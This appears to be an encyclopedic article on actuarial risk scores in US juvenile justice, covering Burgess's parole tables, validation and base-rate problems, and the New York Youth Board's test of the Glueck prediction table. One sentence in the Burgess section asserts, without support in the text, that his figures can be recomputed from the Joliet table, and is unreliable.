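# Actuarial risk instruments in United States juvenile justice: early adoption and its lessons

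## What a juvenile risk score is and how it is tested

An actuarial risk instrument is a fixed set of scored items whose total places a person in a group with a known or claimed rate of later offending. The items are facts such as age at first arrest, the number of past court findings or school attendance, and the total is simple enough to work out on paper. Since the 1970s, juvenile justice agencies in the United States have used these scores to help decide which young people to treat, supervise or confine. Many agencies adopted a score before anyone had tested it on the population they would use it for.

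### From arrest to aftercare

American juvenile procedure varies from state to state and often from county to county, so this outline is simplified. The *Case Flow Diagram* of the federal Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP) gives the usual sequence. Police release an arrested youth or refer the case to juvenile court. An intake officer, usually from the probation department or the prosecutor's office, then dismisses the case, settles it informally (restitution, counselling, a curfew) or files a petition for a formal hearing. Meanwhile the court may hold the youth in a detention centre, but a judge must review the detention, generally within 24 hours. At the adjudicatory hearing, the counterpart of a trial, a judge decides whether the youth committed the offence. If so, probation staff write a report and the judge orders a disposition, the equivalent of a sentence.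 The disposition is usually probation and sometimes placement in a residential facility, often followed by supervised aftercare. In a few cases, a judge instead waives the youth to adult criminal court.

*Juvenile Court Statistics 2023* (Hockenberry and Puzzanchera, 2025) estimates that juvenile courts handled 653,800 delinquency cases in 2023. Of every 1,000 cases, 524 went forward on a petition and 240 ended in a finding of delinquency. Of those 240, 163 led to probation and 66 to placement outside the home. The group of young people gets smaller and its make-up changes at each stage, which matters to anyone who wants to use a score from one stage at another.

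Scores can be used at almost any point along this path. *Prediction and Risk/Needs Assessment* (Hoge, Vincent and Guy, 2013) lists diversion, detention before the hearing, transfer to adult court and disposition. A detention decision calls for a quick estimate of risk over a short period, whereas a disposition or treatment plan also calls for knowledge of problems that staff could address. Most of the ten agencies surveyed for *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Instruments in Juvenile Justice* (Baird, Healy and colleagues, 2013) used the result to set the level of supervision, but practice otherwise varied. Florida staff filled in their form at intake and again every 90 days, Georgia's probation staff filled in theirs within 30 days after disposition, and Arizona's juvenile corrections department used its score in deciding on release. Hoge and colleagues suspected, from informal observation,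 that many systems still relied on unaided judgement or on home-made forms that nobody had validated.

### Burgess and the four generations

The method began with adult parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois Parole Board, reported on the files of 3,000 men paroled from three state institutions. *American Studies in the Prediction of Recidivism* (Monachesi, 1950) describes his method. For each recorded fact, Burgess compared the violation rate of the men who shared it with the average for their institution. At the Joliet penitentiary, 28.4% of all parolees violated parole, compared with 12.2% of those with a record of regular work and 44.4% of those with no work record. Across 21 factors, a man received one point for each category he fell into that had a below-average violation rate. Burgess then grouped the men by total score in an "expectancy table". Of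 the 68 Joliet men with 16 or more points, 1.5% (one man) violated parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points.

Burgess also compared his table with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the results. Among the men they expected to succeed, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time; among those they expected to fail, 30% and 51%. With a cut-off at ten points, Burgess's formula was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted failure. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". The formula's apparent narrow win is unreliable because Burgess had fitted it to the same outcomes it was "predicting", as anyone can confirm by recomputing the 86% and the 51% from the Joliet expectancy table.

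Monachesi also complained that every factor counted for one point, regardless of how strongly it was related to the outcome, and that several factors (work history, "social type", intelligence) may have measured the same thing. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, whose method appeared in 1930, weighted their items to address the first complaint.

Researchers now sort the methods into four "generations", which Baird and colleagues describe. In the first, staff assign a risk level by judgement alone. The second follows Burgess in using short statistical scales, typically with fewer than a dozen items, which researchers built on local data. The items are mostly static factors, meaning facts that cannot improve, such as past offences. Juvenile agencies began to explore actuarial scales seriously in the 1970s. The third generation added dynamic factors, which can improve, such as school attendance or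 the company a youth keeps. The fourth added strengths that may protect a youth and ratings of readiness for treatment, and its forms run from 42 items to about 150. Developers intended most of these later instruments for general use rather than building them on one agency's population. A longer form is not automatically more accurate, although the numbering of the generations suggests steady progress.

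In structured professional judgement, an assessor rates each factor on a similar list but reaches the final rating by judgement, without a formula. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* points out that an actuarial total stands for a probability of reoffending, whereas a rating of "high" from a structured clinical instrument does not. A widely used example for young people is the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY). According to *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore*, it covers a youth's history, social setting and individual traits, along with protective factors.

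### Building a scale and watching it shrink

In this fictional example, a county probation department has files on 1,000 youths who started probation in the same year. Within 12 months, 300 of them had a new court finding. The base rate, the share of the whole group with the outcome, is 30%. Someone had to choose that outcome from several that count as recidivism. For the same youths, the base rate might have been 40% for new arrests and 8% for new commitments to a facility.

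These 1,000 youths are the construction sample. An analyst uses their files to compare the reoffending rates of youths who have some characteristic and youths who do not. Half of the 200 youths first referred to court before age 13 reoffended, against 25% of the rest, so the analyst includes that item. Living with one parent makes almost no difference (31% against 29%) and is left out. Changing schools in the past year looks useful, since 42% of the 50 youths who did so reoffended, against 29% of the others. After forty such comparisons, the analyst keeps six items and gives two points each to the two strongest and one point to each of the other four, which produces a scale from 0 to 8. Cut-off scores then divide the scale into risk levels.

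Next the analyst scores 1,000 youths who started probation a year later. To keep the example simple, they have the same base rate and the same spread across levels.

| Risk level | Youths in each sample | Reoffended, construction sample | Reoffended, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–2 points) | 500 | 15% | 21% |
| Moderate (3–5 points) | 300 | 35% | 35% |
| High (6–8 points) | 200 | 60% | 45% |

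The gap between the low and high groups has fallen from 45 percentage points to 24, but not because of an arithmetic error. Gottfredson and Gottfredson explain in *Accuracy of Prediction Models* that a scale seems to predict well on its construction sample for two reasons: some of the relations it uses would hold in any similar group, and others are peculiar to that sample. Among forty candidate factors, a couple will look predictive by chance, as changing schools did here. Researchers call the loss of predictive power on a new sample "shrinkage". This example uses a large loss to make the effect easy to see; Baird and colleagues found very little when they built simple scales on large samples and tested them on new ones. Researchers can learn the size of the loss only by running such a test.

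Validation tests an instrument on people whose data were not used to build it. A local validation runs that test on the population of the agency that uses the instrument. In a prospective validation, researchers record the predictions first and then wait for the outcomes.

Monachesi built a table for predicting probation violations from the records of 896 juveniles on probation in Ramsey County, Minnesota, between 1923 and 1925. He later checked it against 120 juveniles whom the court placed on probation in 1939 and 1940. Its predictions were close at the ends of the scale but too low in the middle. The table predicted a violation rate of 26.7% for youths with 32 to 35 points, and the actual rate was 34.7%. For those with 36 to 39 points, it predicted 17.6% and the actual rate was 29.0%. Monachesi admitted that some of the difference may be noise, since he had only 120 cases, but errors in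 the middle matter because most decisions that a score could usefully inform concern youths there.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the fictional county treats "high" as a prediction that a youth will reoffend and the other two levels as a prediction that the youth will not. Among the 1,000 new cases, 90 of the 200 high-risk youths reoffend. The other 110 are false positives, youths who were predicted to reoffend but did not. The scale also misses 210 youths at the low and moderate levels who reoffend, so its predictions are correct for 680 youths. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would be correct for 700.

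The further the base rate lies from 50%, the harder it is to predict better than the base rate alone. Gottfredson and Gottfredson give the example of a 20% parole failure rate, where predicting that everyone will succeed is right 80% of the time, more often than a device with 78% accuracy. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan devised an index of how far a table reduces errors below those made using the base rate alone, and applied it to most of the main tables of the time. Only two reduced errors by more than 25%, and several did not reduce them at all. Monachesi reports this candidly, although his own follow-up was among those in which the overall rate would have predicted better than the table.

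The invented scale is still useful. Its high-risk youths reoffend at more than twice the rate of its low-risk youths, and a department with too few officers can use that difference to set priorities. But more than half of the high-risk youths do not reoffend, so the department cannot assume that any particular one will.

False positives can be confusing because people count them against two different totals. In the example, they are 55% of the youths at the high level (110 of 200) but 16% of the youths who did not reoffend (110 of 700). Both figures are correct, and both change when the cut-off moves. A lower cut-off identifies more of the youths who will reoffend but also flags more who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that no statistic can settle where to set the cut-off, since the choice weighs one kind of harm against another. The choice is especially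 difficult with young people because so many of them stop offending. Hoge and colleagues cite a national survey in which violence persisted into adulthood for about half of the youths whose first violent acts came before age 11, but for only about 10% of those who began in adolescence.

Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on a cut-off, such as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Ranking the fictional youths by risk level alone gives an AUC of 0.71 in the construction sample and 0.62 in the new cases.

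All of this assumes that staff fill in the form the same way. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different staff give the same case the same score. If two officers assign the same risk level to 80 of 100 youths, their agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for it. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An item that officers interpret differently adds noise to every total score.

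### Equal AUCs, unequal risk levels

Agencies act on risk levels rather than on the AUC, and two tools with the same AUC can produce very different levels. In this second invented example, both tools sort the same 1,000 youths, 300 of whom reoffend, and both have an AUC of 0.70.

| | Tool A: youths | Tool A: reoffended | Tool B: youths | Tool B: reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 15% | 500 | 14% |
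| Moderate | 400 | 30% | 250 | 44% |
| High | 200 | 60% | 250 | 48% |

With Tool A, the rate of reoffending doubles with each step up the scale. Tool B identifies a low-risk group reasonably well, but its high-risk youths reoffend at nearly the same rate as its moderate-risk ones. A department using Tool B that reserved weekly visits or a locked placement for the high level would treat two nearly identical groups very differently. An AUC can be high even when a tool puts the vast majority of youths at one level. Baird and colleagues therefore used the spread in reoffending between levels, together with the share of youths at each level, as their main test. Some members of their advisory board preferred to compare AUCs and saw little difference between many of the tools. The AUC shows how well the scores rank people before anyone picks the cut-offs, but the table of levels is a less misleading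 guide for deciding what "high" will mean for a particular youth.

### The case against unaided judgement

The main reason to use a score despite these errors is that the alternative, clinical judgement, has a poor record. In 1954 the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a formula or a clinician predicts better when both have the same data and the outcome is a simple one, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. He concluded that the formula was seldom worse and often better. Recht summarises two later reviews. William Grove and colleagues (2000) examined 136 comparisons and found that mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in under 6%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that 52% of comparisons favoured statistical prediction, 38% were about even, and 10% favoured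 clinicians.

Recht argues that this result is nearly inevitable when forecasts are judged by their average score. In the fictional county's moderate group, 35% of youths reoffend. If the penalty for each forecast is the square of its distance from what happened (1 for a new offence, 0 for none), giving every youth a 35% chance produces an average penalty of 0.23, while giving every youth 60% produces 0.29. No single figure for the group does better than its actual rate. An assessor can get a lower average penalty only by knowing something about particular youths that the form leaves out, and by being right about it often enough to outweigh the mistakes.

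In 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport had objected to predicting an individual's behavior from group statistics. He wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the outcome depends on that individual's own life. Meehl agreed that each case is unique, but replied that one can still count how often assessors are right when they judge a case to be an exception.

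The advantage of formulas over human judgement carries over to predicting offending less than the totals suggest. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) notes that in the three recidivism studies in Grove's collection that tracked accuracy, people and formulas were about equally accurate. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* calls it an oversimplification to say that modern instruments beat clinical judgement, and recalls that an excess of false positives discredited psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s. Risk scores can also produce too many false positives.

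The evidence on inconsistency is firmer, though it comes from adult courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) on bail, in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people across the whole range of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest. But the same review covers a comparison by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) in which the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score, produced more false positives than the judges did. It seems that a good formula beats inconsistent judgement on average, but that an agency cannot assume its own formula is good.

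### Three separate questions

Researchers test whether a tool predicts by comparing scores with later outcomes in people who were not in the sample used to build it. Most instruments in use predict later outcomes, but only modestly. Baird and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Schwalbe of 28 studies with an average AUC of about 0.64. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six instruments that adult courts use before trial.

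A scale that passes its test in one place may still predict poorly in another. Suppose a neighbouring county borrows the fictional scale but sends its mildest cases home at intake. The youths who remain will reoffend more often, and "low risk" may now mean a 30% chance of reoffending instead of the 15% stated in the manual. Police practice, school records and how staff fill in the form can differ too. Gottfredson and Gottfredson say the greatest limitation of prediction methods is that researchers develop and validate each device for one outcome, in one jurisdiction, during one period. Scales also become less accurate with age, as Recht stresses, because the population changes faster than anyone updates the points.

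A tool could pass both tests and still change nothing, because judges and probation officers may ignore the score or follow it only when it matches their own judgment. Few studies have tested whether a tool improves decisions by comparing those made with the score against those made without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after agencies adopted an instrument. More than half of the studies carried a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. The first randomised trial in the field covered 1,891 pretrial cases in a criminal court. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, and their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges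 deciding without it.

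## The Glueck prediction table in New York, 1952 to 1963

The Gluecks' weighted scoring became famous through a table in their 1950 book *Unraveling Juvenile Delinquency*. Sheldon Glueck was a professor at Harvard Law School, and Eleanor Glueck was a research associate in criminology there. Most earlier tables dealt with adult prisoners, but this one was for six-year-olds. A caseworker scored a boy's family when he started school, and the total gave his chances of becoming delinquent. In 1952 the New York City Youth Board, an agency that worked to prevent delinquency, scored a group of first-grade boys in the Bronx and waited to see which ones got into trouble.

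### Five facts about a family

The Gluecks compared 500 delinquent boys with 500 Boston schoolboys who had no official record. The delinquents were serious cases, and all but seven came from institutions. Boys in both groups were 11 to 17 years old, and the Gluecks matched the groups for age, intelligence, ethnic origin and residence in poor neighbourhoods. They then looked for differences on 402 factors, from physique to family history.

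Thompson (1953), in *A Validation of the Glueck Social Prediction Scale for Proneness to Delinquency*, describes how the Gluecks chose the table's five factors. They wanted factors that sharply separated delinquent from non-delinquent boys, overlapped little with one another, were easy to find out about and were probably present before the boy started school. The points for each rating are the percentage of boys with that rating who were delinquent.

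| Factor | Best rating | Middle rating | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's discipline | Firm but kindly: 9.3 | Lax: 59.8 | Overstrict or erratic: 72.5 |
| Mother's supervision | Suitable: 9.9 | Fair: 57.5 | Unsuitable: 83.2 |
| Father's affection | Warm: 33.8 | | Indifferent or hostile: 75.9 |
| Mother's affection | Warm: 43.1 | | Indifferent or hostile: 86.2 |
| Family cohesiveness | Cohesive: 20.6 | Some elements: 61.3 | Unintegrated: 96.9 |

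Totals run from 116.7 to 414.7. The share of Boston boys who were delinquent was 8.2% for totals under 200, 37.0% for 200 to 249, 63.5% for 250 to 299, and 89.2% for 300 or more. The Gluecks set the cut-off at 250 because the chance of delinquency rose above one half at that point.

A boy could reach 250 without coming from a terrible home. If both parents were warm but the father was lax, the mother's supervision was only fair and the family had some elements of cohesion, the boy scored 255.5 and the table classed him as a potential delinquent. With a "firm but kindly" father, he would have scored 205. The result therefore depended a good deal on how a rater interpreted such phrases.

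In early checks, the table classified about 90% of boys correctly. Two researchers in New York applied it to 100 boys in an institution for delinquents and found that it would have identified 91 of them. Thompson also got 91% with 100 boys from the records of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an earlier prevention project in Massachusetts. In *Further Validation of the Glueck Social Prediction Table for Identifying Potential Delinquents*, Thompson (1957) added 50 boys from the Boston Juvenile Court and 50 girls in state custody. The table classified 46 of the boys and all of the girls correctly. The girls' result is very weak evidence for the table, because all 50 were delinquent and a rule that called every child delinquent would have done just as well.

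Thompson, by then a part-time assistant on the Gluecks' project, called the table experimental and looked to New York for better evidence. Voss (1963) was blunter in *The Predictive Efficiency of the Glueck Social Prediction Table*, pointing out that 16 of the 18 inquiries Eleanor Glueck had cited in the table's favour worked backwards from known outcomes. Burgess had already objected to this method because a father may turn harsh or erratic after his son has been in trouble for years, in which case a rating made when the boy is 14 is poor evidence about the home he had at six. Eleanor Glueck replied that the five factors were clearly present by school age, a claim that only a study starting with six-year-olds could settle.

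### The boys in the Bronx

Whelan (1955) set out the plan in *An Experiment in Predicting Delinquency*. Whelan, the Youth Board's executive director, had once been a research assistant on the Gluecks' project. The sample was 223 boys, nearly all of those who entered first grade at two public schools between September 1952 and May 1953. The schools were four blocks apart in areas with high delinquency. Of the boys, 131 were Black, 41 were Puerto Rican and 51 were white, about half of them Jewish. The Gluecks' sample had included no Black or Puerto Rican boys, and the Youth Board wanted to know whether the table would work for these groups.

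Social workers visited the homes unannounced because letters sent during the pilot had led parents to think their sons were misbehaving. They told parents that the Youth Board was visiting the whole class, that it wanted to learn about the boys and their problems growing up, and that taking part was voluntary. The script Whelan gives does not mention delinquency. Researchers also interviewed teachers and collected information from social agencies that knew the families.

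Two raters then scored each boy independently. One supervised the project, and the other had already applied the table to institutionalised boys. They agreed on which of the four score bands to assign for 90% of the boys and sent the rest to Eleanor Glueck for a final rating, which was an odd arrangement because the study was testing her own table. Voss complained that nobody had explained how she decided these cases or what ratings she gave.

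The raters flagged 71 boys, 31.8% of the sample, by giving them 250 points or more. They flagged 18% of the white boys, 29% of the Puerto Rican boys and 38% of the Black boys. Part of that difference probably came from the Youth Board's rule that a home with one parent could not get the best rating for cohesiveness. The Board had set this rule beforehand and later admitted that it had no experience to support it. Any rating below the best added at least 40.7 points to a boy's score. Both parents were at home for 88% of the white boys but 58% of the Black boys.

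### The table changes during the test

At first, according to Voss, both the Youth Board and the Gluecks were satisfied with a table that flagged nearly a third of the boys. Early in the study the raters rescored 40 cases, which moved only three boys out of the flagged group. After about five years the Youth Board began trying shorter tables. Wedge (1978), in *A Review of the Literature on the Early Identification of Delinquent-Prone Children*, says it did so because the flagged share was too high and the raters often disagreed about parental affection. The Gluecks checked their Boston data and concluded that a table without the two affection items would predict just as well.

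For the 196 boys in intact families, the Youth Board now used the mother's supervision, the father's discipline and the family's cohesiveness. For the 28 boys whose fathers had no significant part in the family, it dropped the father's discipline as well. (The Youth Board reported a sample of 224, one more than Whelan did.) The number of flagged boys fell to 37, which the Youth Board thought much more realistic.

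In 1960 the city announced that the table had succeeded. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported that the Youth Board's survey had found the table "almost 100 per cent accurate". Mayor Robert Wagner spoke of its "tremendous significance" for preventing delinquency. The newspaper also reported that the boys' careers had agreed exactly with the predictions, but its own figures contradict this. They imply that the table flagged 37 boys, but that only 27 boys had committed offences or shown early signs of trouble.

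Sheldon Glueck published more careful figures the same year. Of the 186 boys who were not flagged, 176 (94.6%) were still non-delinquent. Of the 37 who were flagged, 17 (46%) had offended, including 13 whom courts had found delinquent and four "unofficial" offenders. The 94.6% was only about five points above the rate for all the boys, 89.7% of whom were non-delinquent. Glueck did not mention that the figures came from the shortened tables. Voss worked this out from a later Youth Board report, and he did not count the four unofficial offenders as delinquent because they did not meet the study's own definition. By his count, the tables made 34 wrong predictions, whereas predicting that no boy would become delinquent would have produced 23.

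By October 1961 more of the flagged boys had offended, and the shortened tables were now slightly more accurate, with 28 errors against 30. Voss doubted that such a small gain was worth the effort. He also objected that an investigator who changes the predictions after several years has ended one prospective study and started another.

### Voss's count

The Youth Board had not reported how the original five-factor predictions turned out, so Voss reconstructed the results from its 1961 report. By then the boys had been in the study for nine years, and most were about 15. Three had returned to Puerto Rico, which left 221.

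| Original prediction | Became delinquent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (250 or more) | 24 | 46 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 145 | 151 |
| Total | 30 | 191 | 221 |

The table classified 169 boys correctly, or 76.5%. Predicting that no boy would become delinquent would have been correct for 191, or 86.4%. Two thirds of the boys the table flagged did not become delinquent, and it still missed six of the 30 who did.

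One assumption lies behind these numbers. The shortened tables had only ever moved boys out of the flagged group, so most of the original predictions were easy to recover. The exceptions were 11 Black boys who became delinquent although the shortened tables had not flagged them. Voss could not tell how many of them the full table had flagged. The Youth Board had moved 23 of the 50 flagged Black boys to the non-delinquent group, slightly under half, so he assumed that five of the 11 were among those it had moved. (One passage in his article states the assumption the other way round, but his totals add up only if the full table had flagged five.)

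The assumption makes little difference to the conclusion. The full table would have been right in 71.9% of cases if it had flagged none of the 11 and in 81.9% if it had flagged all of them, both below 86.4%.

Voss also gives the results for each ethnic group. Among boys who did not become delinquent, the original table had wrongly predicted delinquency for seven of 51 white boys (14%), seven of 33 Puerto Rican boys (21%) and 32 of 107 Black boys (30%). This error was therefore about twice as common for Black boys as for white boys. Voss concluded that the table was valid, at best, for lower-class white boys. His figures do not support even that, since only two of the nine white boys it flagged became delinquent, and nine cases are too few to support a conclusion.

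### Why a table that worked in Boston failed in the Bronx

Most of the failure comes from a difference in the base rate, the share of boys who become delinquent. It was one half in the Gluecks' sample because they had chosen equal numbers of delinquents and non-delinquents. In the Bronx it was 30 out of 221, or 13.6%.

By Voss's count, the table flagged 80% of the boys who became delinquent (24 of 30) and 24.1% of the boys who did not (46 of 191). At those rates, in a group of 1,000 boys, half of them delinquent as in Boston, the table would flag 400 of the 500 delinquents and about 120 of the 500 others. About 77% of its flags (400 of 520) would be correct.

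Among 1,000 boys at the Bronx rate, 136 would become delinquent. The table would flag about 109 of them, along with about 208 of the other 864. Only 109 of its 317 flags, or 34%, would be correct. The table distinguishes delinquents from non-delinquents just as well as before, but there are now many more non-delinquents who can be wrongly flagged.

If a table flags a share *h* of delinquents and a share *f* of non-delinquents, and the base rate of delinquency is *b*, then the share of its flags that are correct is *hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Wedge quotes an estimate that 4% of American adolescents were delinquent. At that rate, the same table would be correct for 12% of the boys it flagged.

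The chances of delinquency printed beside each score are wrong for the same reason. They assume equal numbers of delinquents and non-delinquents, but the ratio in the Bronx was 30 to 191. A score from 250 to 299 was supposed to mean a 63.5% chance, or odds of about 1.74 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the Bronx ratio gives about 0.27 to 1, or a 21% chance. For scores of 300 or more, the same correction lowers the chance from 89.2% to 56%. The Gluecks had put the cut-off where the chance passes one half, and in the Bronx that point was nearer 300 than 250.

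These corrected chances fit what happened rather well. The raters had put 48 boys in the lower of the two flagged bands and 23 in the higher. The printed chances predict 51 delinquents among them and the corrected ones about 23, while Voss counted 24. If Voss's assumption is roughly right, the family ratings probably sorted the Bronx boys by risk about as well as they had sorted the Boston boys. But the Youth Board could not use the printed chances, which came from Boston, to tell how likely a Bronx boy with a given score was to become delinquent.

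This could have been learned without a nine-year study. Fergusson, Donnell and colleagues (1975) recall in *The Prediction of Juvenile Offending* that in 1951, the year before the raters began work in the Bronx, the sociologist Albert Reiss recalculated the Gluecks' chances of delinquency for a population with 10% delinquents. The table's predictive power dropped dramatically.

### The defence and the critics

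Sheldon Glueck rejected the comparison with a prediction that nobody will offend, because such a prediction identifies no one. He wrote that the critics were "confusing the counting of heads with the weighing of heads". He was right that a rule that finds none of the 30 future delinquents is useless to an agency that wants to help them, whereas the table found 24. But he also claimed that the table was much more accurate than the critics' rule, and by his own figures it was less accurate. The Youth Board would also have had to treat 46 boys who did not need it to reach those 24. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan asked whether any prevention agency could afford that.

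The Youth Board's final report came out in 1963, too late for Voss to discuss it except in a footnote. He found that the report gave five-factor results for a different group of 240 boys, 57 of them flagged, and used another three-factor table for the original boys, with the mother's discipline in place of the father's. The final results, as Wedge reports them, are impressive. The Youth Board had added more white boys to the study, so the results cover 301 boys, followed to their 17th birthdays. Of the 33 boys with a high predicted risk, 28 became delinquent, compared with seven of the 243 with a low predicted risk and nine of the 25 with an "even chance".

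The advertised accuracy of 95.7% leaves out those 25 boys. Even if all 25 count as errors, the table was right in 87.7% of cases, while predicting that nobody would offend would have been right in 85.4%. More seriously, the Youth Board settled on this table after following the same boys for years, so nobody can tell how accurate it would be for other boys.

In a 1965 article, *The Case of the Premature Claims*, which Wedge summarises, Alfred Kahn mainly criticised the Youth Board for altering its scale several times until it fitted one particular population. In a validation, he wrote, "the rules of the game may not be changed en route". Kahn did not think the study had validated the Gluecks' table at all. Even if one accepted all the study's claims, he added, it would show only that a highly skilled and well-funded staff, with unlimited time to settle disagreements, could train itself to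 use such a scale.

The fullest statistical defence came from inside the Gluecks' own organisation. In *Verification of the Glueck Protection Table by Mathematical Statistics*, Labrie (1970) used a computer to choose the best predictors from the Boston data. A five-item equation built this way classified up to 83% of the boys correctly. A five-item schedule that the Gluecks had published in 1966 was equally accurate and used many of the same items. This is good evidence that the Gluecks had chosen sensibly from their data, but Labrie tested every equation on the Boston sample, so the results do not show how well the items would work for other boys.

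Labrie also defended the equal groups. He argued that a sample with few delinquents gives little information about them, and that an unequal sample would presume that each new boy belonged to the larger group. The first argument is a fair reason for building a table on equal groups, but it does not justify reading the resulting percentages as a real boy's chances. Labrie added that the table was for boys whose backgrounds already gave them a high potential for delinquency. The Bronx boys had such backgrounds, and 86% of them were still non-delinquent after nine years. Fergusson and colleagues quote a reviewer who called Labrie's paper "a mystical superstructure" that avoided the basic problems of sampling and base rates, and say they cannot disagree.

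*The Glueck Social Prediction Table: An Unfulfilled Promise* (Weis, 1975), published in the journal that had carried much of this debate, was also critical of the table. Wedge cites from it a study at a child guidance clinic in Dallas, where the table correctly identified 92% of the delinquents but also flagged 77% of the non-delinquents. At those error rates and the Bronx base rate, about 16% of flagged boys would become delinquent, only slightly more than the 13.6% of all boys.

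### Promotion and actual use

The Gluecks' supporters had large ambitions for the table. Whelan hoped that schools might routinely apply it to new pupils, and that the scores would be "mighty weapons" in winning money for prevention. In 1957, while the Bronx boys were still in primary school, The Harvard Crimson's *Predicting Delinquency* suggested that the Gluecks' research might produce a new weapon against delinquency. A 1963 profile in the same newspaper, Levine's *Gluecks Pioneer in Delinquency Study*, reported that some judges thought the scores might help them sentence juveniles. It also said that another of the Gluecks' tables would have kept 85% of a group of 200 military offenders out of the army. That figure came from a study done after the men had offended, and the army had not used the table to screen them. The Gluecks themselves warned against applying their tables mechanically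 in place of clinical judgement.

The Maximum Benefits Project in Washington, D.C., came closer to practice. From 1954 it took in 179 children with behaviour problems, chosen by teachers who thought they needed professional help. The table gave 158 of them scores above 250. Levine reports that 81% of these predicted delinquents had become delinquent by 1963, and that 20 of the other 21 children had not. If both figures cover the whole group, the table was correct for 83% of the children, while predicting delinquency for every child would have been correct for 72%. The table may well have helped, then, to sort children who were already in difficulty. As Voss pointed out, however, the project had no comparison group of non-delinquents, and some of the children may already have had police or court records when the staff scored them.

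The scores did have one definite consequence within the Bronx study. The Youth Board referred 31 flagged boys at one of the two schools to that school's child guidance clinic. Flagged boys at the other school received no planned treatment, so that the researchers could compare the two groups. The referrals complicate the error count slightly, because a boy whom the clinic kept from delinquency would count as a false positive. Kahn saw no evidence that the clinic had helped any of them. Apart from these referrals, Whelan, Voss and Wedge name no court, school system or public agency that used the table to make decisions. It seems to have remained a research instrument, though a widely publicized one.

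### The risk of the label

The referrals also bear on the objection that worried psychologists most. The Council of the Society for the Psychological Study of Social Issues warned, with the New York project in mind, that teachers and others would treat children identified as future delinquents as "bad" and isolate them. This would increase the children's sense of alienation and make them more likely to offend, so a child wrongly identified might become delinquent because of the prediction.

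Whelan's account casts doubt on Wedge's claim that this could not have happened in New York because only the researchers knew the ratings. The clinic's staff knew which boys had come to them through the study, and remarked that these boys' parents were among the hardest to reach. The sociologist Jackson Toby thought the label mattered less than what followed from it, since a child sent to a special programme can see that he is being treated differently from his classmates.

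There was little research to settle the matter. Wedge cites a 1975 review that found no clear evidence that labels have lasting effects on a child's adjustment or self-image, but the review mainly concerned children labelled as mentally retarded. He also suggests that extra help might benefit a wrongly flagged child, who probably has problems at home or at school anyway. This is possible, but nobody had measured how such help affected wrongly flagged children.

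### What California and New Zealand concluded about use

Wedge wrote his review for the California Youth Authority, the state's agency for young offenders. Despite what he had read, he recommended that the authority support new prediction scales. He also wanted it to validate them by following children for years and to study how being labelled affects a child. He found that most of the literature favoured making predictions between the ages of 10 and 13 rather than at six, and he preferred teachers' judgements combined with school records to ratings of family life.

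The Bronx data give some support to that preference. By the end of third grade, teachers had reported behaviour problems in 105 of the 301 boys, including 35 of the 44 who later became delinquent. Teachers' ordinary reports thus identified 80% of the future delinquents, and 33% of the boys they reported became delinquent. Both figures are almost the same as Voss's for the five-factor table. The reports came up to three years later than the scores but required no home visits.

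Wedge favoured using predictions cautiously. Schools would offer tutoring or family counselling to children who already had problems, without labelling them, and more intensive help to those who did not improve. A wrong prediction does less damage under this scheme because the child's present difficulties justify the help.

New Zealand's Joint Committee on Young Offenders ran a much larger test of a different instrument. In 1967 teachers completed the Bristol Social Adjustment Guide, a checklist of classroom behaviour, for 5,472 ten-year-old boys. Fergusson and colleagues followed the boys' court records to the end of 1973, built a score from 37 of the items and checked it on boys whose data they had not used to build it. The AUC was 0.71, somewhat better than the average of 0.64 that Schwalbe later found for juvenile instruments. But only 10.7% of the boys had offended, so predicting that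 none would offend was right 89.3% of the time, and no cut-off on the score was right more often. One of the more useful cut-offs flagged 21% of the boys. It identified 45% of the later offenders, and 23% of the boys it flagged went on to offend.

The researchers could raise the AUC to 0.77 by dividing the boys by race and social class, but this made a boy's estimated risk depend partly on his race and his family's status. They still did not think the score was efficient enough at such a low base rate. They accepted that a professional already dealing with a troubled child might use the risk figures when deciding how much time and effort to give the case. But they wrote that nobody should ever use the guide to sentence a young offender, to decide on a disposal, as the basis of a probation officer's or social worker's report, or to screen large numbers of children for potential delinquents.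 Every government department on the committee endorsed that view.

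## The spread of a model points scale through juvenile probation, 1984 to 1998

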